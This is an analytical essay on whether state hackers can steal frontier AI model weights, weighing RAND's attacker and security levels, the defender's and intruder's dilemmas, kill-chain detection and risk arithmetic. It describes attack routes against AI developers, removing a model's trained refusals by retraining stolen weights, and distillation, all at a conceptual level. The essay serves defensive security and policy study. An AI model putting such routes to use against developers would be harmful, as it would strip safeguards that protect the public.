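# Does the attacker's advantage hold for frontier AI model weights?

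## Model weights, who might steal them and how security is graded

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer produces them by training the model, which means running vast amounts of text, images and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the outputs. The finished weights are an ordinary computer file, which takes up terabytes for the most capable models. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model.

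Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are expensive to make and increasingly important to national security, so their weights are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Many people think such a theft is only a matter of time. They argue that a determined state will always get in, because the defender has to stop every attempt. The opposing argument is that a thief has to get through many stages unseen, and the defender can prevent the theft by catching any one of them in time. Either argument is hard to judge without knowing what the thief is after, how capable the thief is, and what "secure" means.

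### What a thief gets

Most people now discuss the problem using the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND. RAND focused on weights rather than training data or source code because the weights result from all the expensive inputs. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 English words. Those prices are old, but the gap between them is what attracts a thief, who pays to run the model without paying to train it.

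Besides computers, the thief needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and RAND thought a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, points out that a stolen weight file gives its new owner a working model at once, while a stolen training technique is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

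That model also comes without most of its restraints. Developers limit misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests and by adding filters and monitors that check its inputs and outputs. The filters and monitors run on the developer's own systems, so they are not included in the file. The trained refusals are stored in the weights, and someone who can change the weights can remove them with further training.

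Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide good evidence on this because a thief and a downloader are in much the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this evidence and found that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's, and that nobody can reliably monitor how they then use it. The developer also can't take the model back. Websites can delete the copies they host, which hinders casual users, but copies on private disks remain, and the developer's later fixes reach those copies only if their holders choose to install them.

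RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer irreversibly lost control of one of the best models of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Those were leaks rather than break-ins. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

### Where the weights are, and who needs them

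It would be simpler if the file sat in one vault. RAND listed five environments in which a developer may have to protect it:

- the cluster of linked chips on which the model trains
- the research systems on which staff modify and study the trained model
- servers that run the model for the company's own employees
- servers that answer requests from paying customers over the internet
- the premises of another organisation that runs the model independently

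Servers that run a finished model, usually called inference servers, need its weights to answer queries. A popular model therefore has many working copies, on machines with some connection to the outside world.

Some of those machines belong to other companies. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services through which customers can reach its Claude models. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon's cloud business deploys models inside its own network, in an account dedicated to each model's provider, and the provider cannot access that account. This keeps customers' data away from the AI developer, but it also means that the safety of that copy of the model depends on Amazon's staff and systems as well as the developer's.

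Few people need to read the whole weight file. Most work with a model consists of sending it inputs and looking at outputs, which staff can do through a restricted interface that doesn't expose the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that better interfaces make the choice much easier, because a researcher who can use the model but not copy it is a smaller risk.

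### Some terms from the security trade

Many intrusions start from a flaw in software. Once the maker knows of a flaw, it can issue a fix, called a patch, that protects customers who install it from that flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker and the wider security community do not yet know about or have not yet dealt with. The name refers to the number of days they have had to respond. No patch exists for a zero-day, so keeping software up to date does not protect against it.

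Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who steal something or help someone else steal it. Because of that access, they don't need to exploit a security flaw. They may act out of greed or resentment, or because a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened them. An outsider who takes over an employee's account can look much like an insider, which is one reason RAND treated the two threats together.

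After breaking in, a thief still has to move the data out of the victim's systems, which is called exfiltration. Dwell time is the time between the intruder's entry and the victim's discovery of it. If the dwell time is longer than the thief needs to find the weights and get them out, the victim discovers the theft too late to reverse it.

Organisations test their defences by hiring a red team, a group with permission to attack them as a real adversary would. RAND recommends outside testing from its second security level upwards. From the third level, it recommends an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, whose tasks include acting as an insider.

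### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and people who study insider threats. With their help, it compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories are hacking in the everyday sense: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it.

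These four categories contain only 15 of the 38 vectors. The others are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual routes to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means getting information or access through people. The AI category includes distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs without ever obtaining its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that US agencies say China-based companies are doing this to American models. A company can be excellent at conventional cybersecurity and still leave most of the list unaddressed. RAND says explicitly that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

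Almost every vector had a precedent. RAND listed a vector if it found evidence of successful real-world use, if most experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. They judged eight vectors to be probably beyond the first three classes but within reach of the fourth or fifth. A company that plans only for criminals could overlook those eight and be badly exposed to a state.

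Each class of attacker has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined as protection good enough to stop attackers in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions but rename the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how. The older names are still widely used.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
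| OC1: amateurs | 1 | several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | SL5 |

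The figures for OC3 describe an outside gang. An insider has far less money and skill but starts with access. RAND put the two in one class because robust defence against either takes a similar investment.

The last two rows cover operations by states, which have resources beyond those in the money column. An OC4 operation also has vast existing infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations of this kind a year. OC5 covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. The people who run them have expertise years ahead of anything public, and they use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Because the classes describe operations, the same intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against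 another.

The defences required at each level are cumulative, and their cost rises quickly. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from reputable commercial products and sensible habits. At SL2 the company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and applies the industry's best practices everywhere, but it is not yet preparing for insider threats. SL3 adds protection against insiders, with restricted interfaces to the weights and two independent layers of security, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights. At SL4 the defender no longer trusts ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and needs four independent layers, largely because a state may hold a stock of zero-days. SL5 requires eight layers and, except where the model is serving users, keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection.

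In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve because several necessary measures did not yet exist. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about state attackers. Their views were fairly close on the first three attacker classes and on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they differed about fundamentals on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. This disagreement is nearly the whole dispute about the attacker's advantage, and the experts RAND consulted did not resolve it. RAND suspected that its scores were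 too low, because many of the national security experts said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Each score estimates whether a single operation could carry out a given attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. The scores are therefore of little use for judging a hardened target. RAND also noted that when many operations of the same class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation.

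### What "secure against a state" means

Taken literally, "state-proof" describes nothing, because no file that people use is safe from every government forever. The term becomes usable when it means a probability that theft will fail, over a given period and against a given level of effort. In an online discussion among people who work on AI risk, one participant proposed calling security "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. By top priority he meant one of the three cyber operations that China cared about most that year, and he equated the standard roughly with SL5.

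The match with SL5 is approximate. RAND defined SL4 as a system that can "likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. "Most" could mean 60%, well short of 80%. The security levels also have no stated time period except the one in the definitions of the attackers they are meant to stop, which is a year for OC4 and an unspecified number of years for OC5.

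The period makes a large difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk is the same in every month. If the chance of keeping the weights safe over two years is *p*, then over *T* years it is *p* raised to the power *T*/2:

| Period | If 90% safe over two years | If 80% safe over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97% | 95% |
| 1 year | 95% | 89% |
| 2 years | 90% | 80% |
| 5 years | 77% | 57% |
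| 10 years | 59% | 33% |

The same defences could thus make a theft unlikely this year but more likely than not within ten years. The real risk is less even, because a long operation may produce nothing for a year and then everything in a week, and defenders may or may not improve in the meantime. But people who say that a state will get the weights "eventually" and people who say that a developer can hold out may well be referring to different time periods in the table.

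Which row matters depends on how long the weights are worth keeping secret. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Once an equally capable model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing the older one, so two years may be longer than a single model needs protection. But the longer periods matter over a company's lifetime, because a developer keeps replacing its best model with a better one, often on the same systems, and an intruder who is still inside when the next one arrives can take that instead.

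The number of attackers also matters. The proposal concerns one effort by one country. If three states each made an independent attempt of that quality, the chance of withstanding all three over two years would be between 51% and 73%. A developer facing ten standard operations at OC4 would have to hold the chance of success in each to about 1 or 2% to keep the same 80 to 90% chance of withstanding them all. These calculations treat the attempts as unrelated, which overstates the attackers' chances, since a defence that stops one attempt is more likely than average to stop the next.

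A participant who had worked in formal security immediately questioned what the proposal meant by "top priority". He asked whether it meant the top three concerns of the Chinese state as a whole, on a level with its own survival. If so, he said, the only way to offer 80% protection for two years was not to create the model. The author explained that he meant cyber operations only, in effect OC5. The critic still thought two years unreasonable for a file in daily use, and doubted that any company would accept the isolation that RAND's top level requires.

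OC4 and OC5 both describe state operations, but an OC4 attacker has a tenth of the people and a hundredth of the money, and is limited to methods it can use a hundred times a year. A developer might reasonably hope to meet the 80 to 90% standard against an OC4 operation while having no prospect of meeting it against an OC5 one.

All of this concerns a foreign state working in secret. RAND mostly assumed the same in its analysis, and warned that companies would find their weights much harder to protect if their own government were willing to use its domestic powers against them.

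## The defender's dilemma, premise by premise

The claim that a state will always get the weights applies the defender's dilemma, an old saying in computer security that the attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time.

### Where the saying comes from

The belief behind the defender's dilemma is almost as old as computer security. Jason Healey, who wrote a history of cyber conflict, recalled on The CyberWire's podcast *Threat Vector 8.15.24* (2024) that he had found statements from 1970 and 1972 that nobody could secure a computer in an open environment and that the red team always gets through. *Understanding and Disrupting Offensive Innovations* (Healey and Alperovitch, 2020) quotes Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer who complained in 1979 that few if any security controls of the day had kept a red team from easily reaching whatever information it wanted.

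*Computers at Risk*, a 1991 American report, offered an explanation for those results. According to OODA Loop, it noted that an attacker needs a single vulnerability while the defender has to cover all of them. The same reasoning was already familiar outside computing. In 1984, after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, the Provisional IRA announced that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always".

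It is unclear who coined the phrase "defender's dilemma". ExtraHop's *Rethinking IDS* (2020), a security vendor's blog post, credits a 2015 RAND report with making it widely known, but the phrase was in use much earlier. O'Reilly's contents list for *Writing Secure Code*, a programmers' handbook from the early 2000s by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, includes a part on the attacker's advantage and the defender's dilemma. The dilemma has four principles, none of which constrain the attacker: the defender must guard every point, can prepare only for known attacks, must be vigilant all the time and has to play by the rules. In 2009 the security specialist Richard Bejtlich wrote in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that he thought everyone knew the idea.

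### RAND's 2015 report

RAND published *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015) for people who work in cybersecurity, nine years before its report on model weights. It draws on interviews with 18 chief information security officers, the executives who run an organisation's defences. Most of them thought that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. The sample was small and not random, so it shows only that the belief was common among people in the job.

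The authors' own argument is milder than their title. They assumed that a company should minimise the combined cost of attacks and defences, which for most companies means tolerating some successful attacks. They also split an attack into two stages. "External hardness" is the chance that the organisation keeps an attacker from gaining a foothold, and "internal hardness" is the chance that it keeps a foothold from turning into a serious compromise. If we call these *E* and *I*, the chance of a successful attack in a given year is

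(1 − *E*) × (1 − *I*)

A company that keeps out only 10% of attackers but contains 80% of those who get in has an 18% chance of serious harm. If either rate were 100%, the attack would fail. The model therefore contradicts the popular version of the saying, in which getting in once is enough.

Libicki and colleagues ended their report cautiously hopeful. Software was improving, security products were multiplying, and pessimism about security had given security chiefs more influence. They also noted that attackers weigh effort against reward, so a company can deter many of them without being impenetrable. The exception was a state intelligence service determined to get in, which they thought only a nearly impenetrable system could keep out. That exception is the part of their report that matters for weights, but it is one of their opening assumptions, and neither their interviews nor their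 model established it.

### The argument for weights and its arithmetic

Applied to a frontier model, the full argument has five premises:

1. There are many ways in.
2. One of them is enough.
3. No defender can close them all.
4. The attacker chooses the time and can try again after a failure.
5. One loss is permanent.

So, the argument concludes, a determined state will succeed.

The arithmetic behind it is simple. Suppose a thief has *n* routes to the weights and each works with probability *p*. A single route fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the routes are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one works is

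1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an attacker tries all 38 attack vectors on RAND's list, and each independently has an illustrative 2% chance of working, at least one will work 54% of the time. A defender who stops each attack with 98% reliability is therefore still more likely than not to lose.

| Chance that each route works | 5 routes | 38 routes | 38 routes, each tried three times |
|---|---|---|---|
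| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| 2% | 10% | 54% | 90% |
| 5% | 23% | 86% | over 99% |

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured. RAND's experts scored feasibility from 1 to 5, and those scores are not probabilities.

Independence matters just as much. If each of the 38 routes has a 2% chance of working, the chance of a theft could be anywhere from 2% to 76%, depending on how the routes are related. It is 2% if they all depend on the same weakness, so that either all of them work or none does. It is 76% if no two routes ever work in the same circumstances, because the chances then add up. The true figure is probably below the 54% for independent routes, because a company that is careful about one kind of attack tends to be careful about others.

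Using 38 as the number of routes is also a problem, because the formula needs complete routes, each of which ends with the thief holding the weights. RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if the thief needed other attacks to get them. Most of the 38 are therefore parts of routes. For example, one is expanding existing access, which requires the attacker to have got in some other way. The list also includes a military takeover, which isn't covert theft, and distillation, which doesn't obtain the weights. A thief could combine the parts into far more than 38 routes, but many of those would share a step, so a defender could stop them all by blocking that step.

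The 54% is best read as showing that small risks add up, and it is worth very little as an estimate of how likely a state is to steal a model. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that, since attackers often fail, people should ask under what conditions the offence has the advantage. The five premises can be tested by asking under what conditions each one holds.

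### Many ways in, and no way to close them all

The premise that there are many ways into an AI company is hard to dispute, given RAND's list and the real cases behind it, but many of those ways don't lead to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 attack vectors against a developer's research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A spy could pick up some of that know-how from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, but a weight file is a single digital object that nobody can memorise.

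A mathematical argument supports the claim that no defender can close every hole. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined a large software product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy, who works for the IRA, can spare 1,000 hours a year and so finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has ten million hours a year and finds 10,000. Although Brian spends 10,000 times as many hours testing, the chance that he finds Paddy's bug is only 1%. Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what his own inputs imply, but the smaller figures strengthen his point.

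The calculation assumes that different testers find different bugs. If they tend to find the same easy ones first, Brian's extra effort helps much more.

Anderson also considered how a defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. A single fix may remove a whole family of bugs. The defender can also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that the makers of big software platforms would do this, because it would make work harder for the outside programmers they wanted to attract.

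An AI developer can keep the code that guards its weights small, because outside programmers don't build anything on it. The restricted interfaces RAND recommends are a step toward this, though they wouldn't stop a bribed administrator or a tampered chip. The premise is therefore safe to assume for a company as a whole, and for its people and hardware, but much less so for a small, carefully checked piece of software around the weights.

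### Getting in and getting the weights

The weakest premise is that an attacker needs only one way in. In Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection*, a security analyst who admitted repeating the defender's dilemma in talks called it true if the attacker only cares about getting in once. A reader replied that it was a "largely unsubstantiated axiom", since even untargeted attacks now involve several steps.

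ExtraHop's blog post shows how easily entry can be mistaken for the whole attack. In its example, an attacker sends a deceptive email to 100 employees, each of whom has a 4.7% chance of clicking on it. The one-of-many formula gives a 99% chance that somebody clicks. The formula fits here because the attempts are easy to make, numerous and much alike. But the 99% is only the chance of a click, and ExtraHop then describes how much the intruder still has to do.

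The two-stage model of Libicki and colleagues describes the theft of weights better. If a thief has a 54% chance of getting into the company and one entry in five leads to the weights, the chance of theft is about 11%. It would be 54% only if every entry led to the weights, which is an unstated assumption of the premise.

Sometimes that assumption is close to the truth. In a flat network, which has few internal barriers, an intruder on one machine can reach most of the others. Bejtlich conceded in 2009 that in most places a foothold quickly meant "game over" elsewhere on the network. An insider whose job includes reading the full weight file is in an even better position, because he starts past most of the barriers and only has to get the data out. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

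The assumption fails when the weights sit on separate servers behind a restricted interface and the intruder controls only an ordinary employee's laptop. In a similar case, RAND's scoring rules do not count an attack as a success if it only lets the attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions, because this brings the attacker no closer to the weights. This matters to anyone who takes the 38 vectors as evidence for the defender's dilemma.

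### What a failed attempt costs

The fourth premise is that the attacker can retry without limit. In the table above, trying each of the 38 routes three times raises the chance of success from 54% to 90%. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker and that the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the last.

Failure is certainly cheaper for a state than for a criminal. RAND warned against judging a system's security by what it would cost to build an attack from scratch, since states maintain stocks of tools that they use many times. The extra cost of one more operation can be small. (Whether attack is cheaper than defence overall is a separate question, treated later.)

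Whether the odds stay the same depends largely on whether the defender notices the failed attempt. If it doesn't, the next attempt may have a better chance, because the attacker has learned something about the target. If the defender does notice, it can close that hole and look for similar ones. It can also report a zero-day to the software's maker, who can then patch it for every customer, and the attacker loses a tool it may have been using against many other targets.

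The Brighton bombing shows how much a failed attack can set back the attacker. The bomber had left a partial palm print on the hotel's registration card. Police matched it to him three months after the explosion, and in June 1985 they arrested him with four colleagues and found their list of further targets. The IRA still had other people and other bombs, but any new attempt would have to go ahead without those five.

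Two researchers at Berkeley put such costs into a model. Fultz and Grossklags, in *Blue versus Red*, assumed that an attacker gains *L* from a success, that the defences stop a share *H* of the attack, and that the attacker has a chance *c* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*, whether or not the attack works. A full-strength attack on one target is then worth

*L*(1 − *H*) − *cF*

If the loot is worth 100 and the defences stop 90% of the attack, the attacker expects to gain 10. With a 5% chance of being caught, the attacker would expect a loss only if the penalty exceeded 200, twice the value of the loot. In the model, the one-of-many formula also applies to the attacker. If the chance of being caught is *c* per target, someone who attacks *k* targets gets caught at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At 2% per target, an attacker with 38 targets has a 54% chance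 of being caught.

A state caught in an attack stands to lose tools, access and diplomatic goodwill. Fines and prison sentences are rare, because a government is unlikely to hand over its own hackers and, as Fultz and Grossklags noted, enforcement gets harder when several jurisdictions are involved. An OC4 operation shares its methods with perhaps a hundred others that year, so exposing them could disrupt those operations too. For an OC5 operation against one of the few targets that matter most, a state may accept the loss and try something else. The premise therefore describes the most determined attackers reasonably well, but it is a poor approximation for routine espionage.

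Even unlimited retries don't guarantee success unless the chance of success stays above some minimum. If a developer's risk of theft is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance of theft over an unlimited period is only 19%. Halving the risk every year would be a remarkable achievement against an adversary who is also improving, but the example shows that whether theft is inevitable depends on how fast the two sides improve, not just on the attacker's patience.

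### A loss nobody can reverse

The fifth premise is stronger for weights than for most data, because a developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card or a company can change a stolen password.

Fultz and Grossklags gave their defenders a choice between protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, and self-insurance, such as keeping backups, which reduces the harm if one succeeds. Where self-insurance costs no more than protection, a defender in their one-on-one model has no reason to pay for protection. A developer worried about theft can barely self-insure. A backup lets it keep using its model but does nothing about the thief's copy. The closest substitute is to release a better model, which makes the stolen one less valuable but doesn't recover it.

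Permanence also means that a developer has to care about the cumulative chance of even one theft of a model's weights, which is what the one-of-many formula calculates. A shop that loses a little to fraud every month, by contrast, can treat the average loss as a running cost. Permanence makes a successful theft more harmful, but it doesn't change the chance that a state will get through good defences.

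### When the weakest link decides

The defender's dilemma is exactly right in what economists call a weakest-link game, where everyone's protection equals the lowest level that any one defender provides. A traditional example is an island surrounded by dikes, where each landowner maintains one stretch and the sea comes in over the lowest one.

Fultz and Grossklags compare this with games in which the average effort or only the best effort counts. Suppose ten defenders share a secret. Nine of them each stop 99% of attacks, and the tenth stops only 60%.

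| What determines everyone's protection | Share of attacks stopped | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest defender | 60% | 40% |
| The average defender | 95% | 5% |
| The strongest defender | 99% | 1% |

The ten defenders have done the same work in every row. In the first row, further spending by the nine careful defenders would achieve nothing.

Model weights fit the first row whenever several places hold a complete copy. A thief who takes the file from a cloud provider's servers doesn't need to break into the developer's research cluster. Derek Clark and Kai Konrad modelled this kind of contest in 2007, with one defender who has to protect several points and an attacker who needs only one.

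The effect is considerable even when no copy is badly protected. If attackers had an independent 4% chance of stealing the weights from each of the five environments on RAND's list over two years, the developer would have an 18% chance of losing them from at least one. The remaining 82% chance of losing none only just meets the lower end of the 80 to 90% standard for being "state-proof". To reach 90%, the developer would have to cut the risk in each environment to about 2%.

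Incentives weaken security further when different organisations hold the copies. Each has little reason to protect its copy much better than the least careful holder, because the thief will target that holder instead. Fultz and Grossklags found that strong protection by everyone becomes less likely as the number of defenders grows, if each has some small chance of failing to keep up. They cite the economist Hal Varian's conclusion that weakest-link situations favour small teams. This gives a developer reason to keep fewer copies, let fewer organisations hold them, and require every holder to meet the same security standard.

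The weakest-link model applies across copies because any one copy gives the thief everything. But each copy sits behind a series of barriers, and the thief has to get past all of them, preferably without anyone noticing. The opposing argument, the intruder's dilemma, starts from this requirement.

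## The intruder's dilemma and the kill chain

The reply to the defender's dilemma came out of a long argument on a security mailing list. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, doubted that companies could detect skilled intruders. He challenged those that had spent a million dollars on detection equipment and staff to find out when they had last caught a hacker. Richard Bejtlich answered "today" in *Going against the Gradient* (2008).

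In 2009 Bejtlich put his side of the argument on a slide and called it "the intruder's dilemma". He wrote that the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start responding. An indicator is any trace of an intrusion, such as an unfamiliar program or a connection to a strange server. Even one compromised computer offers several. The intruder leaves more traces by moving on to other computers, so a bigger intrusion is more likely to be noticed. A thief who has to get from an employee's laptop to the servers that hold the weights has to make the intrusion bigger.

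Bejtlich claimed only that noticing an intruder lets the defender begin a response, which may still come too late. He also admitted that detection depends on what defenders can see. Security teams often have little control over what they can see, because they don't own the computers they would need to watch.

One subscriber, in a message titled *APT*, objected that Bejtlich was generalising from an unusual team. Many defensive teams consist of former network or firewall administrators, few of whom have the skills to analyse so much data. The objection is serious for ordinary companies, but a leading AI developer can afford specialists. By 2014 Aitel himself accepted, in a message quoted in Guido's *C2* (2014), that the difference between the two sides "really does blur quite a bit" among leading defenders.

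### The seven stages

The detailed version of the argument came from Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor that foreign spies have often targeted. In 2011 three of its employees, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, published *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, which borrows the military term "kill chain". For the US armed forces, a kill chain is the process of finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, choosing a weapon, attacking and assessing the result. They call it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the process. The paper applies the idea to intruders, who must complete seven stages in its model.

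| Stage | What the intruder does | How a defender might notice | How a defender might block, slow or mislead the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Statistics on website visits | Firewall rules |
| Weaponisation | Hides attack code and a remote-access program in an ordinary-looking file | Network monitoring | Automatic blocking on the network |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, usually by email, website or USB stick | An alert employee | Web filters, antivirus scans, delaying messages |
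| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a software flaw or by fooling the user | Monitoring on the computer | Patches, memory protection |
| Installation | Leaves a backdoor for later access | Monitoring on the computer | Confining programs, antivirus software |
| Command and control | Directs the backdoor from an outside server | Network monitoring | Blocking, slowing or redirecting the connection |
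| Actions on objectives | Collects and removes data, or moves to other computers | Audit logs | Limits on network traffic, decoy systems |

The original table sorts the defences under six verbs from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Of its 42 boxes, 20 are empty, including the whole "destroy" column. Every stage has an entry under "detect", but the final stage has none under "deny" or "disrupt". A defender who first notices the thief at that stage can record what is happening, slow it down or offer a decoy, but the table lists no way to block the thief.

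Hutchins and colleagues concluded that "just one mitigation breaks the chain" and that intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders". Chandra McMahon, Lockheed Martin's security chief, likewise said that the attacker "has to be correct every step of the way", according to IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011).

The first claim is true almost by definition for a single attempt, which fails if the defender blocks any necessary stage. The second claim needs more support, because the intruder can change something and try again. Hutchins and colleagues argued that intruders who keep trying tend to reuse tools and infrastructure, so a defender who studies each failed attempt can recognise the reused parts next time. In their argument, persistence is therefore a liability for the attacker, rather than the strength it is in the defender's dilemma.

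### Three emails in March 2009

Their evidence was a series of emails to Lockheed Martin employees. On 3 March 2009 the company's response team spotted a suspicious message to five people who had all received malicious emails before. The sender posed as a real employee of a professional society for aerospace engineers. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The team stopped the attempt, analyzed the file and recorded its features, including the email's route, the method of hiding the code and the backdoor it would have installed.

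Another email arrived the next day, with a new subject and different recipients. It came through a different internet address, but the sender's account, the attack code and the installer were the same. The team blocked it and added the new address to its records.

The third attempt, on 23 March, came from a different sender and went to different people, with a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup attached. The file used a zero-day that Microsoft publicly acknowledged ten days later and patched on 12 May, so a company relying on patches would have been exposed for 50 days. But the attacker had sent the email through the same internet address as on 4 March, with the same installer and backdoor. The team blocked this one on delivery too.

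The case is a counterexample to the idea that a zero-day guarantees entry. A new exploit gets the intruder past one stage, but defenders can still detect the intruder's familiar tools at other stages.

We can't infer from one success how often this works. Hutchins and colleagues chose the case from their own company's records, which omit any intrusions the company never noticed. A security team that stopped only 5% of the attempts against it would still have a 99% chance of at least one success to report after 100 independent attempts.

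The defenders' success was also fairly narrow, since the paper describes the overlap between the third attempt and the first two as "minimal". A more careful attacker would have changed the address, the installer and the backdoor as well as the exploit, leaving the defenders little to recognise.

Lockheed Martin was not an average defender either. Slides from Lockheed Martin (2015) describe a network producing 1.75 billion sensor events a day, with roughly 200 terabytes of storage for recorded traffic. In Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack*, the company's Steve Adegbite said that the method took a multimillion-dollar investment and made sense only for organisations that expect this type of attacker. Frontier AI developers expect this type of attacker and have the money, so the case is more relevant to them than to most companies, though it concerns emails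 to office workers rather than an attack on a model's servers.

### From traces to behaviour

An attacker could have changed the features that exposed the third email. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, looked for signs that would last longer. In *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK™-Based Analytics*, Strom, Battaglia and colleagues (2017) called it trivial for an intruder to change internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files. Whatever software an intruder uses, it is harder to avoid exploring the network, obtaining passwords or copying tools between computers. The researchers therefore recommended watching for behaviour as well as for known tools.

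MITRE's ATT&CK is a public catalogue of this behaviour, compiled mainly from reports of real intrusions. It distinguishes tactics, the intruder's immediate goals, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. MITRE built the first version in 2013 and released it in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018).

By 2017, MITRE's ATT&CK framework divided the last three stages of the kill chain into ten tactics: persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, execution, collection, exfiltration, and command and control. MITRE had originally treated collection as part of exfiltration, but separated them because an intruder may gather data some time before moving it out, and the defender can look for either activity.

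MITRE tested behavioural detection in six war games in 2012 and 2013, on about 250 computers its staff used for daily work. The red team began with access to one machine. Several weeks later, a team of defenders searched the records, knowing only roughly when the intrusion had happened.

In the first game, the defenders were inexperienced but found a significant amount of the activity, partly because the red team was deliberately noisy. For the second game, the red team renamed its tools and avoided obvious actions. Many of the detection rules from the first game then found nothing, which, along with gaps in the monitoring, led to the defenders' worst result of the six games. In the third game, the defenders found most of the activity but struggled to work out what data the red team had taken and how it had kept its access.

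The games show that intruders leave traces even among the normal activity on a working network. They are much weaker evidence that defenders can stop a theft, since the defenders were reconstructing events weeks afterwards. The second game also shows that intruders can adapt to behavioural detection, though this takes more effort than changing an address.

David Bianco, then a security specialist at the American retailer Target, generalised the argument in a talk, *Five Lies and a Truth* (Bianco, 2021). In a later version of the talk (Bianco, 2022), he named it "the attacker's dilemma": attackers have to get everything right throughout the attack, while defenders need to detect them only once.

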